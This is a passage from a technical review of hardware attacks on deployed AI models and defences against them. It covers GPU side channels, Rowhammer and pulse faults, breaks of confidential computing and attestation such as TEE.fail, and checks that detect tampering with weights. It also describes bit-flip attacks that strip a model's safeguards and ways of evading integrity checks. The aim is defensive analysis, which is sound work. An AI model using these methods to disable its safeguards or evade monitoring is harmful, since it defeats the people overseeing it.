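*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes the first attack of this kind between separate GPUs, on an NVIDIA DGX-1 server. Linked GPUs can read each other's memory, and the data passes through the cache of the GPU that holds it, so a spy on one GPU can monitor the cache of another. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) lists information about a model among the data that can leak this way. It also describes Leaky DNN, an attack on time-sliced GPUs that recovers details of a model's architecture from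 delays when the GPU switches between programs.

The links between GPUs also leak information. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) used congestion on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, to identify which application another user was running, without needing special permissions. *NVBleed* (2025) reports similar leaks from NVLink's delays and traffic counters, including one between virtual machines, the separate simulated computers that cloud providers rent out on one server.

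MIG prevents Rowhammer between customers, but it does not stop every leak. According to *PAGE404* (2026), customers on one GPU still share the counters and driver that help move pages of data between memories. By measuring delays in these moves, a spy can detect what another customer is doing. The spy can also learn something about a customer's work on the central processor when that customer isn't using the GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes another leak, through the main memory that GPUs in one machine share.

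From this kind of timing, an attacker can generally learn when a program uses memory and how much, but not the numbers it reads. Timing is therefore better suited to identifying an application or its architecture than to stealing weights. The main exception is when the secret determines which part of memory the program reads. For instance, a language model looks up each token in its own row of a table, so an attacker who can tell which rows are in a shared cache can work out which tokens the model is using.

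Attacks have also recovered text from models running locally on ordinary processors. Alhalawani and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Adiletta and Sunar that recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs a local model's answers from cache traces. These attacks require a spy program on the victim's machine, whereas the Raspberry Pi attack requires someone to get close to the device.

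Some attackers can measure a chip's power use remotely. Some clouds rent out FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can rearrange. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on these chips that recovered a model's inputs from changes in power use, without physical access.

### How a leak helps an attacker cause a fault

An attacker who wants to corrupt a model with an electromagnetic pulse has to send the pulse at the right moment. In FATCAT, Horvath and colleagues used a second probe to measure the GPU's emissions, which triggered the pulse generator. On the Jetson Orin Nano, one trace shows Llama processing a prompt for about 30 milliseconds, then generating each token in about 20 milliseconds.

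A fixed delay would be less reliable, because the time taken to read a prompt depends on its length and on whether the serving program has already stored part of the work. With part of the work stored, reading the same prompt took only 20 milliseconds. The order of tasks on the GPU also varies between runs, so hitting a layer deep in the model is difficult even with a good cue.

A Rowhammer attacker has to find rows in the same memory bank, but a program normally can't see where its data is physically stored. Lin and colleagues use timing to find which addresses share a bank. Reading two addresses alternately is slow if they are in different rows of the same bank, because the memory controller has to keep switching rows. An ordinary program can time many pairs of addresses to map the banks and choose which rows to hammer.

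Faults could also help an attacker interpret a leak. To find out which earlier layers feed into a later one, Kurian and colleagues set the weights of one layer at a time to zero and watched how the emissions changed. They suggest that an attacker could use fault injection to zero the weights on a victim's device, but they did not try it.

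## Does confidential computing protect a model on someone else's machine?

Confidential computing can prevent a host's software and administrators from accessing a running model, but it gives much weaker protection against a host who is willing to open the server. In 2025, researchers bypassed it on current Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000.

Deployers and model suppliers both want protection from the host, the party that controls the machine. A deployer who rents a GPU wants to keep prompts, answers and perhaps privately trained weights from the cloud company. A supplier who places closed weights on a customer's servers wants to stop the customer from copying them. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a program has to decrypt the data before computing with it.

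### How the hardware keeps the host out

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. On current servers it usually contains a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, which never leaves the processor. The processor uses this key to encrypt data on the way to main memory and decrypt it on the way back, so the host's software can read only encrypted bytes.

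This area does not include the GPU. NVIDIA extended the protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell and Rubin generations. NVIDIA has published few technical details, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of the design by observing an H100 and its drivers (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

When the GPU starts in confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that takes up most of its memory. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million register addresses. Normally about 8% of the reads returned a nonzero value, but in confidential mode only 1,042 (0.02%) did. NVIDIA has not documented what these registers do, so the team could not tell whether any of them is dangerous.

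The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory either, so the two exchange data through an unprotected buffer. A program in the virtual machine encrypts the weights or a prompt with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the result in the buffer. The GPU fetches it over PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region. The GPU sends answers back the same way. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also describes a newer method that encrypts the link itself and needs no buffer. Linux gained its first support for that method in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's drivers still used the buffer.

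### How attestation decides who gets the key

A dishonest host could run an ordinary virtual machine and claim it is confidential. Attestation is meant to expose this. The hardware signs a statement about what it is and what software it has loaded, and the customer checks the statement before sending anything secret.

The processor's signed report contains a hash of the software the virtual machine started with. Gu and colleagues describe the GPU's reports in more detail. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. At startup, the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which signs its reports. A checking program in the virtual machine follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA server that none has been revoked. It then requests a report with 64 records, which contain hashes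 of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compares these hashes with NVIDIA's list of correct values. If everything matches, the user can start using the GPU.

A supplier can require the customer's machine to pass these checks before the model can be decrypted. The supplier delivers the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The customer's machine sends both reports to that server, and if they pass, the server sends the key to the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the weights. The customer has the encrypted file and the machine but not the key.

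The reports cover only what the hardware measures. The GPU's report describes its firmware and settings but not the weights, so the software in the virtual machine has to check those. A flaw in that software also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine controls the GPU and holds the shared keys.

The host also supplies some of the data that a virtual machine reads at startup, including tables that describe the machine's hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes an attack called BadAML in which the host hides code in these tables. The virtual machine's operating system runs the code, which can then read and change the private memory. The attack requires no physical access. TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but the customer also needs a list of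 correct values to compare the measurements with.

Servers with several GPUs have another gap. On Blackwell machines where customers share the switch that links the GPUs, a customer can verify the processor and the GPUs' confidential mode. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the customer cannot yet verify the software that manages the switch, or the routing tables that determine where the switch sends data.

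### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Secrecy means the host cannot read the data, integrity means it cannot change the data unnoticed, and freshness means it cannot put back an old copy. Without freshness, an attacker could save the encrypted bytes of a faulty safety setting and restore them after a program has corrected the setting. The old bytes would decrypt without error.

The strength of each guarantee depends on where the data is:

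| Where the data is | Secrecy | Integrity and freshness |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Encrypted | Protected from the host's software; limited protection from physical tampering, and none from physical replay |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Contents encrypted; some control data readable | The GPU detects changed or repeated contents, but some control data is unprotected |
| GPU memory | Not encrypted; the firewall blocks the host | The firewall blocks the host |
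| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted on Hopper; encrypted on Blackwell | Authenticated on Blackwell |

Jain and colleagues explain that the GPU keeps the weights unencrypted in its memory because decrypting them on every pass would slow it down too much. To read them, an attacker would have to get past the firewall or reach the memory physically. On these GPUs, the memory is in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package to probe the memory would probably destroy the chip.

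The encryption on the PCIe link uses a counter that changes with every message, so an old message fails the check if someone resends it. Main memory has no such counter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes TDX as detecting replayed memory, but Intel writes that TDX "does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks". Both statements can be true only if the paper's claim is limited to software attacks.

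Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the transfers. The GPU's control processor receives encrypted commands, but the host can read and change the headers that track their order. It could use this to repeat, reorder or skip commands, though the team did not show that doing so changes a model's answers. They could not fully check the path that carries weights and prompts because NVIDIA's software for it is closed, so their finding that this path encrypts its data is partly an educated guess. They tested one H100 at a time and reported the problems to NVIDIA.

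Confidential mode helps against Rowhammer attacks between customers, because each GPU belongs to one customer at a time in the arrangements *The Serialized Bridge* lists. The host can still switch the machine off. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) also point out that the host shares physical hardware with the protected virtual machine, so side-channel attacks remain possible.

### Three attacks on server memory

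In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the encrypted main memory of servers. Each uses an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, traces the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, to memory encryption without integrity or freshness protection.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Access | Result |
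|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 memory; Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Brief physical access | Read and changed memory protected by SGX; faked attestation for SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 memory; Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Physical access | Extracted the key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 memory; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Forged Intel attestations; extracted signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

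SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX still depends on it because an SGX program holds the key that signs attestations for both.

Battering RAM interferes with memory addressing so that two addresses point to the same location. The attacker can then use one address to copy or replace encrypted data that belongs to the other. Intel (2025) states that an integrity mode on its newer server processors gives additional protection against such attacks.

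WireTap and TEE.fail only observe encrypted memory traffic, without changing it. They work because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. If a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer sees only two patterns. An observer who learns which pattern means "yes" can read every later answer without breaking the encryption.

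Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) applied this to Intel's attestation software in *TEE.fail*. When the software signs something, it repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, and a few bits of the secret key determine which entry it looks up each time. The team recognised the scrambled form of each entry and so worked out the key from a single signature. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping server memory at about $170,000, but the team used second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools.

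Older SGX processors for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel gave up this stronger design to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel told them that no update can change the encryption in processors it has already sold.

Eavesdropping on main memory is a poor way to copy a model directly. Each 16-byte encrypted block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have so many possible combinations that an observer could hardly build a useful dictionary of them. An attacker who wants the weights would do better to obtain the decryption key, and forging an attestation is one way to get it.

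### What TEE.fail means for GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign a report about any software on any computer, including one with no protection. According to the Ritual developer's post, Intel's checks gave a forged report the highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense.

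The team presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from a GPU. Such an attestation shows that a real GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The customer depends on the processor's attestation to know that the software passing on the GPU's attestation is genuine and controls that GPU. Once the processor's attestation is forged, the customer has no reliable evidence of either.

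Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with two applications, a service for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. Both relied on Phala Network's dstack toolkit, so the test does not show that every service combines the two reports in the same vulnerable way.

The team did not steal a commercial model, but the consequences for one are fairly clear. If a supplier's server accepted a forged report, it would send the decryption key to an ordinary machine, whose owner could copy the key and then the weights. The host could also read a deployer's prompts, or run an altered or cheaper model while the attestation report showed the right software.

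### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD both exclude these attacks from the protection they promise. Intel did not register the first two as vulnerabilities, on the grounds that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. Intel maintains that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", and it plans no fix.

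The companies claim less protection in these notices than in some of their other documents. Intel's white paper on TDX lists capturing, modifying and rearranging memory among the physical attacks that TDX helps resist, and excludes only replay from that protection.

NVIDIA's threat model, by contrast, covers an attacker who has physical access to the server and tampers with the traffic between processor and GPU, but not one who opens the GPU's package, according to Gu and colleagues. NVIDIA tells developers that a trusted execution environment blocks even "anyone with physical access to the servers". That is hard to reconcile with the processor makers' exclusions, because NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a processor that has its own protection (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*), and a customer who buys both gets the weaker of the two guarantees.

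Intel and AMD do not appear to have changed their position in 2026. Chuang and colleagues reported that year that both companies still considered the attacks out of scope, and AMD's notice lists no revision since October 2025. Meanwhile, Intel (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI work, based on TDX and the newer encrypted link to devices.

### Does a guarded data centre close the gap?

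The usual reply is that attackers cannot get near the servers. The Ritual developer, otherwise critical of the technology, takes this argument seriously. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably notice.

This is a good defence against strangers and a fair one against a single dishonest employee. Its weakness is that an attack can be quick. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed for TEE.fail at three minutes, while the Ritual developer puts it at about 15. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team considers rogue cloud employees, technicians and law enforcement plausible attackers, along with anyone who can tamper with memory modules during manufacture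 or shipping.

The reply also assumes that the customer's machine is in the guarded building, which a standard Intel attestation does not show. An attacker can extract a key from a server at home and use it to forge attestations without visiting the data centre. According to the Ritual developer, an attestation from Google's confidential virtual machines contained no signature tying the machine to Google, so a private machine running Google's published firmware could produce one that looked the same. Microsoft's attestations did include such a signature.

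Intel is working on a remedy. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes that the owner of an Intel machine, or someone acting for the owner, sign a statement linking the owner's name to the identifier that appears in the machine's attestations. A customer's checking program accepts the name only if the identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation. The proposal is still a draft. Intel's tool makes the statements valid for five years by default, so a machine could change owners well before its statement expires, though the issuer can choose a shorter period.

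Knowing who owns the machine helps a deployer who trusts a particular cloud company and fears impostors. It doesn't help if that company is the attacker, because then the guards and technicians work for the attacker. The deployer then has to rely on the contract and the company's interest in its reputation. A cloud company that attacked a customer would be risking its whole business if anyone involved talked. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the post, thinks that removing the host from the list of trusted parties was always a bad aim. She sees the purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", for example when a government orders a cloud company to hand data over.

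### Closed weights in the customer's building

That argument from reputation is weaker when a supplier places closed weights on a customer's premises, as Google does with Gemini. The customer owns the building, and only a few people may need to keep an attack secret. If the customer also controls the operating system, it has everything TEE.fail requires and unlimited time. If an outside company manages the machines, as with Google's product, the customer would first have to take over the operating system or extract a key from another server.

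NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to preserve the confidentiality and integrity of models on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Mandakolathur are more careful in their white paper, where they count restricted entry and vetted technicians among the measures that secure a system. On a customer's premises, the customer decides who may enter and who counts as vetted.

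The remedies Chuang and colleagues propose don't fit this case well either. They suggest checking that a machine is in a secure cloud, or sending secrets only to individual processors known to be in safe places. A supplier could record each processor's identity before delivery, so the customer couldn't move the model to another machine by forging a report with a different identity. But the customer could still open the approved server and extract its key. A statement of who owns the server would only confirm that the customer does.

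Confidential computing still makes theft harder for most people in the customer's organisation. An administrator could otherwise copy the weights with ordinary software, perhaps from another country. Confidential computing means a thief needs physical access to the server, some skill and the willingness to tamper with it, as long as the software has no exploitable flaw. This may be enough protection against a careless customer or a single disloyal employee. But $1,000 of equipment is a small obstacle to a customer determined to copy a model that cost millions to train, so the supplier has to rely mainly on its contract with that customer and on inspecting the machines.

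## How can a running model be checked for tampering, and what does it cost?

A host can detect most lasting changes to a model's weights with checks that slow the model by a few percent. Faults that affect only one answer are harder to catch, because the stored weights are correct when the next check runs. Someone who uses a model on a remote host can test whether it is the right model, but the most sensitive tests require a copy of the weights. Few researchers have tested any of these methods against an attacker who knows how the check works.

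### Checking the weights in memory

The serving program can hash the weights just after loading them, store the hash in a protected place, and recompute it at intervals. If the new hash differs, at least one bit has changed. Horvath and colleagues recommend this check in their FATCAT study.

The first hash has to come from correct weights. If a pulse corrupts them during loading, the program records the hash of the corrupted weights, and every later check passes. The supplier could prevent this by publishing hashes for each converted format of the weights as well as the original file.

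A check takes at least as long as reading all the weights once. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, and the SXM version of NVIDIA's H100 reads 3.35 TB per second:

140 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.042 seconds, or 42 ms

The GPU needs the same 42 ms to read the weights when it generates a single token. A model this large is normally split across several GPUs, which can read their shares in parallel and finish sooner. Calculating the hash takes time on top of reading the weights. Sending the weights to the central processor for hashing would be much slower, because a PCIe link needs more than two seconds to move 140 GB at about 64 GB per second.

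If a check runs every T seconds and a fault is equally likely at any moment, the fault goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average.

| Time between checks | Share of time spent reading weights | Average time a fault goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.2% | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 0.42% | 5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 0.07% | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 0.007% | 5 minutes |

An attacker who knows the schedule can tamper with the model just after a check and go undetected for almost the full T seconds until the next one. The host could hold back each answer until the model passes the next check, but users would then wait longer.

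Horvath and colleagues suggest saving time by checking only the parts that matter most for safety, such as the matrices behind a model's refusals. But an attacker could find other targets, as Guo and colleagues did when they left the most sensitive part of Llama 3.1 8B out of their search.

A checksum is quicker to calculate than a cryptographic hash but easier to evade. The simplest kind adds up the weights in a group. If the stored weights are 5, 3, −2 and 7, the sum is 13. Flipping the top bit of the 5 turns it into −123, and the sum drops to −115, which reveals the fault. But if an attacker also flips the top bit of the −2, it becomes 126 and the sum is 13 again. Finding altered weights that produce the same cryptographic hash is practically impossible. Horvath and colleagues also mention keyed hashes, which an attacker cannot calculate without a secret key.

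An attacker with root access can bypass all of these checks by replacing the checking program or the stored hash. Checks on the weights also miss changes to other data in memory, such as the instruction that GPUBreach altered in NVIDIA's matrix library.

These checks also miss the KV cache, which needs its own check. Yamamoto and Matsuura modified vLLM to hash each shared block when it is complete and again whenever a request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the program discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 bit flips they introduced and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without faults. A bit that flips after the check but before the GPU reads the block can still affect one batch of requests.

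They measured no slowdown, but they sent one request at a time on a machine whose GPU and central processor share memory. On a server with separate GPU memory, the program would have to copy about 2.25 MiB per block to the central processor. With 2,000 tokens of standing instructions, that is nearly 300 MB per request. The maintainers of vLLM declined the change because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

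### Catching faults that last for one answer

A transient fault leaves the stored weights intact, so hashing them finds nothing. The host has to check the computation itself.

One option is to reject or cap values that are too extreme to be genuine, but this can miss many faults. In the FATCAT study, Horvath and colleagues sent pulses while a robot's model was processing its images and instruction. Of these pulses, 16% led to invalid numbers, which a simple check catches. Another 18% changed the robot's plan without producing invalid numbers, though mostly by a small amount.

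Limits also fail against an attacker who stays within them, as the SBFA attack on language models does.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) builds value limits into the memory's error-correcting code. It sorts values into numerical ranges and protects only the label that identifies each value's range, whereas ordinary error-correcting codes protect every bit equally. If a bit flip moves a value into another range, the code recovers the original label and replaces the value with a typical one from the original range. It leaves changes within a range uncorrected.

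*RangeGuard* takes no more space than the 2 bytes of ECC that GPU memory already stores with every 32 bytes of data, but it can cope with errors across up to 64 bits. In simulations, Llama 3.2 1B kept working when one bit in a million was wrong, and did slightly worse at one in 100,000. It would require a new memory controller. The published results concern random errors, and an attacker who knew the ranges could look for damaging bit flips that keep values within them.

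*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) supports protecting some bits more than others. In an image generator, flips in the lowest fraction bits of 1% of the numbers changed the pictures only modestly, while flips in the sign and exponent bits at the same rate ruined them.

Another option is to do each calculation twice and compare the results, or three times and take the majority. This roughly doubles or triples the work, which *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) calls impractical at scale. Horvath and colleagues suggest repeating only important operations, such as loading weights and storing activations, but did not measure how much work this would add. Repetition works well against pulses, because an attacker would have to cause the same error twice, but it doesn't help if both calculations read the same corrupted weight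 from memory.

A program can check matrix multiplication with less computation. Suppose a layer has the inputs 2 and 3. The first input has weights 1 and 4, and the second has weights 5 and 2. The outputs are 2 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 17 and 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14, which add up to 31. The program can get the same total by multiplying each input by the sum of its weights: 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. If it calculated the weight sums in advance, a mismatch between the two totals reveals an error in the weights or the arithmetic. For a matrix with 4,096 outputs, the check requires calculating one more output and adding up the original 4,096. With 16-bit numbers, rounding makes the totals differ slightly, so the check has to tolerate small differences.

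Such checks also cover faults in the GPU's own circuits, which memory ECC does not. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated these faults for more than three million computing hours and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors. Experiments that flip one bit at a time are therefore a poor guide to these errors.

### Test inputs with known answers

The host can also periodically feed the model a fixed input and compare the result with a stored one. Tahmasivand and colleagues compare the numbers from the model's final layer, which reveal much smaller changes than the text does. They flipped one random bit at a time in ten language models, 500,000 times per model, and ran the test after every answer of up to 200 tokens.

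| Length of the test input | Single flips detected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 40 tokens | 81% to 99.6% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 200 tokens | 91% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 29% |

The ranges show the differences between models. Longer inputs detect more flips because they use more of the model's weights in more combinations. With 200-token inputs, the length the paper recommends, five of the ten models don't reach its headline detection rate of more than 94%. But most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and didn't meaningfully affect the models' predictions.

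If the test fails, *LM-Fix* locates the faulty weights and recalculates them from stored reference data. This is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model, but the reference data takes up 2% to 5% of the model's memory.

The test also caught every flip set from two attacks that remove a model's safeguards, including PrisonBreak, but neither attack was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the test input could look for flips that leave the test result unchanged. This would probably be easiest in a mixture-of-experts model, where a flip in an expert that the test input doesn't activate doesn't change the result. None of the ten models was a mixture-of-experts model.

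Tahmasivand and colleagues write that their method handles faults in any part of the computation, including the arithmetic, but it can handle only faults that are still present when the test runs. If a pulse corrupts only the user's answer, the test gives a normal result a moment later.

### Models that tolerate flips

Training a model to withstand bit flips is expensive for large language models and can make them worse at their normal tasks. Liu and Chen instead change how a trained model stores its weights. Their method, Rotated Robustness, spreads the large activations in outlier channels over many channels.

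Spreading one activation over *n* channels divides its size by √n. An activation of 6 becomes 3 in each of four channels, or 0.375 in each of 256. The method applies a matching change to the weights in advance, so the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. A flipped weight then multiplies a much smaller number.

Liu and Chen tested this on eight models with 8-bit weights, using an attack that searches for the most damaging bit flips one after another. They repeated the search for each defence, with access to the protected weights but not to the defence's settings. They counted a model as failed when its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose above 100.

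| Defence | How it works | Result of the repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | All eight models failed after 2 to 18 flips |
| FaR | Rewires vulnerable connections | All eight failed within 46 flips |
| RADAR | Stores a short signature for each group of weights and switches off groups that no longer match | All eight failed within 100 flips |
| Rotated Robustness | Spreads large activations over many channels | Two failed, after 79 and 99 flips; six survived 100 |

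RADAR also failed in every trial with random flips in 0.03% of the bits. With 512 weights per group, each group had about 1.2 flips on average, so RADAR switched off much of the model. It may do better against a few scattered faults.

Rotated Robustness slowed prompt reading by 5% to 14% and answer writing by 0.5% to 10% on an H200 data-centre GPU. QuaRot, an existing method designed to make models more compact, also spreads out activations and did about equally well on five of the eight models. Some compact models may therefore already have part of this protection.

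Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows every detail of the defence. This attacker needed thousands of flips to recreate the effect of a single ruinous flip. But that figure applies only to repeating a known failure, and a new search might find an attack that needs fewer flips. The defence also leaves the quantisation scales unprotected.

### Checking a model on someone else's machine

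According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a host could save money by substituting a smaller model, compressing the weights further or shortening the context. It adds that if the host did this only occasionally, customers could not tell from the output text. Tests for these changes can also reveal some hardware faults.

Repeating a request and comparing the answers doesn't work as a check for tampering, because an untampered model's answers can also vary. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order depends on the GPU and on how many other requests it is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

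One method of checking for tampering allows for rounding differences between the host's and the tester's computations. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model and the seed, the number that determines the host's random choices. The trusted copy processes the prompt and the host's answer in one pass, which is faster than generating an answer, and scores the possible tokens at each position. The tester then measures the gap between the top score and the score of the token the host chose. If the top token scored 9.1 and the host's token scored 7.4, the gap is 1.7. Honest hosts chose the top-scoring token more than 98% of the time, and the disagreements came from rounding.

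With 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly separate honest hosts from ones that had compressed the weights to 4 bits. Two tokens are enough if the host also sends a short summary of the model's activations. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the host and the tester used different types of GPU.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on compressed models, wrong settings and simulated software bugs, but not on bit flips. A flip that makes most answers worse should be easy to notice. One that changes a single fact would show up only if the tester happened to check an answer that used that fact, and a spot check would probably miss a pulse that spoils only one answer.

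The tester also needs the model's weights. A supplier can check a cloud company that hosts its closed model, and anyone can check a company that hosts an open model, but a customer of a closed model cannot use this method. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes the same limitation in TOPLOC, an earlier method based on activations.

Standard tests of ability are less sensitive but don't require the tester to run the model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open Kimi models, developed after finding widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions. They cover settings, image input, long answers, tool calls and programming, and take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The checks work well for finding faulty installations, but they would probably miss a few flipped bits that change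 one answer. A host that recognised the tests could also run the correct model just for them.

A cryptographic proof would let the customer check the computation without access to the weights. The supplier publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and the host proves that it used exactly those weights to compute the answer. *Sable* (2026) describes this as the only approach whose guarantee anyone can check afterwards by relying on cryptographic assumptions alone. If a bit in the committed weights had flipped, even an honest host could not produce a valid proof.

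Proofs have been far too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove.

Newer systems reduce the computation needed by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of layers, in models with up to 70 billion weights, so it can miss a fault in another layer. Its hashes also leave out some of the model's parameters, such as those in the normalisation layers. *FlashProve-Next* aims to work with closed models as companies actually run them, but its proof allows a small fraction of the calculations and tokens to be wrong. That is suitable for catching hosts that do less computation than they should, but a brief fault could cause few enough errors to go undetected.

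### Stopping and noticing flips in the memory itself

ECC is the only one of these defences that owners of an A6000 can switch on. It takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 GB, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. ECC repairs single bit flips but not the clusters of flips that GPUThor can cause.

Stronger codes could repair more errors. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, an NVIDIA study, proposes codes that take up no more space than today's and cut the risk of silent errors by a factor of up to 100,000. The researchers based these codes on errors caused by neutron beams, which imitate natural radiation, so the codes might protect less well against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

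Two other techniques aim to prevent Rowhammer flips. With per-row activation counting (PRAC), the memory chip keeps a counter for every row. When a count gets too high, the chip makes the memory controller pause while it refreshes the neighbouring rows. Because every row has its own counter, an attacker can't use decoy rows to push other rows out of a small tracker. Refresh management is simpler. The controller counts activations in each bank and regularly gives the chip extra time for refreshes, but the chip must still identify the rows at risk.

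The DDR5 standard for main memory includes both techniques, and the HBM3 standard for data-centre GPUs includes refresh management. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used either. A year later, the GPUThor study suggested that refresh management may be one reason some GDDR6X cards showed no bit flips. It also noted that nobody has measured the overhead of such defences on GPUs.

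Hosts can watch for attacks with the GPU's error counters. Lin and colleagues point out that a sudden rise in corrected errors or retired memory rows can reveal hammering. This is useful because natural errors are rare on a single card. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run in which 16,384 H100s had 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors, or about one per GPU every 34 years. GPUThor caused about one such error an hour on its A6000, a far higher rate, though the two cards use different types of memory.

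The corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing, so the host has to read it often and react to the first rise. Ordinary users can also read the counter, which helps an attacker find weak memory cells. A silent triple bit flip does not cause the GPU to retire a memory row, so it leaves less evidence than an error that crashes the card.

None of these memory defences is designed for electromagnetic pulses, which can corrupt many neighbouring bits at once. Horvath and colleagues recommend shielding the memory connections and adding sensors that reset the device when they detect a pulse, but did not test either.

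### Who can install each defence

| Defence | What it catches or prevents | What it misses | Who can install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weights in memory | Lasting changes to the weights | Faults that last for one answer; changed program code | Whoever runs the serving program (host or deployer) |
| Hashes of shared KV-cache blocks | Changes to stored keys and values | Flips between the check and the read | Whoever runs the serving program |
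| Limits on extreme values | Invalid or enormous numbers | Harmful changes of ordinary size | Whoever runs the serving program; the hardware maker for *RangeGuard* |
| Repeated computation | Faults that last for one answer | Corrupted weights that both runs read | Whoever runs the serving program |
| Test input with a stored result | Most lasting changes to weights or code | Faults that last for one answer; parts the input doesn't use | Whoever runs the serving program |
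| Rotated Robustness | Reduces the damage from flipped weights | Flips in quantisation scales | Model supplier or deployer |
| Replaying a host's answers | Wrong or compressed models, wrong settings | Rare faults in answers nobody checks | Anyone with the weights; the host must share its seed or allow answers without random choices |
| Cryptographic proof | Departures from the committed model | Layers or errors outside the proof's scope | Host, using the supplier's commitment |
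| ECC | Single flips | Some clusters of three or more | Hardware maker builds it in; host switches it on |
| PRAC and refresh management | Rowhammer flips | Pulses and voltage faults | Hardware maker |
| Error monitoring | Sudden rises in memory errors | Silent errors; further errors once the counter stalls | Host |

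## How likely are these attacks outside the laboratory?

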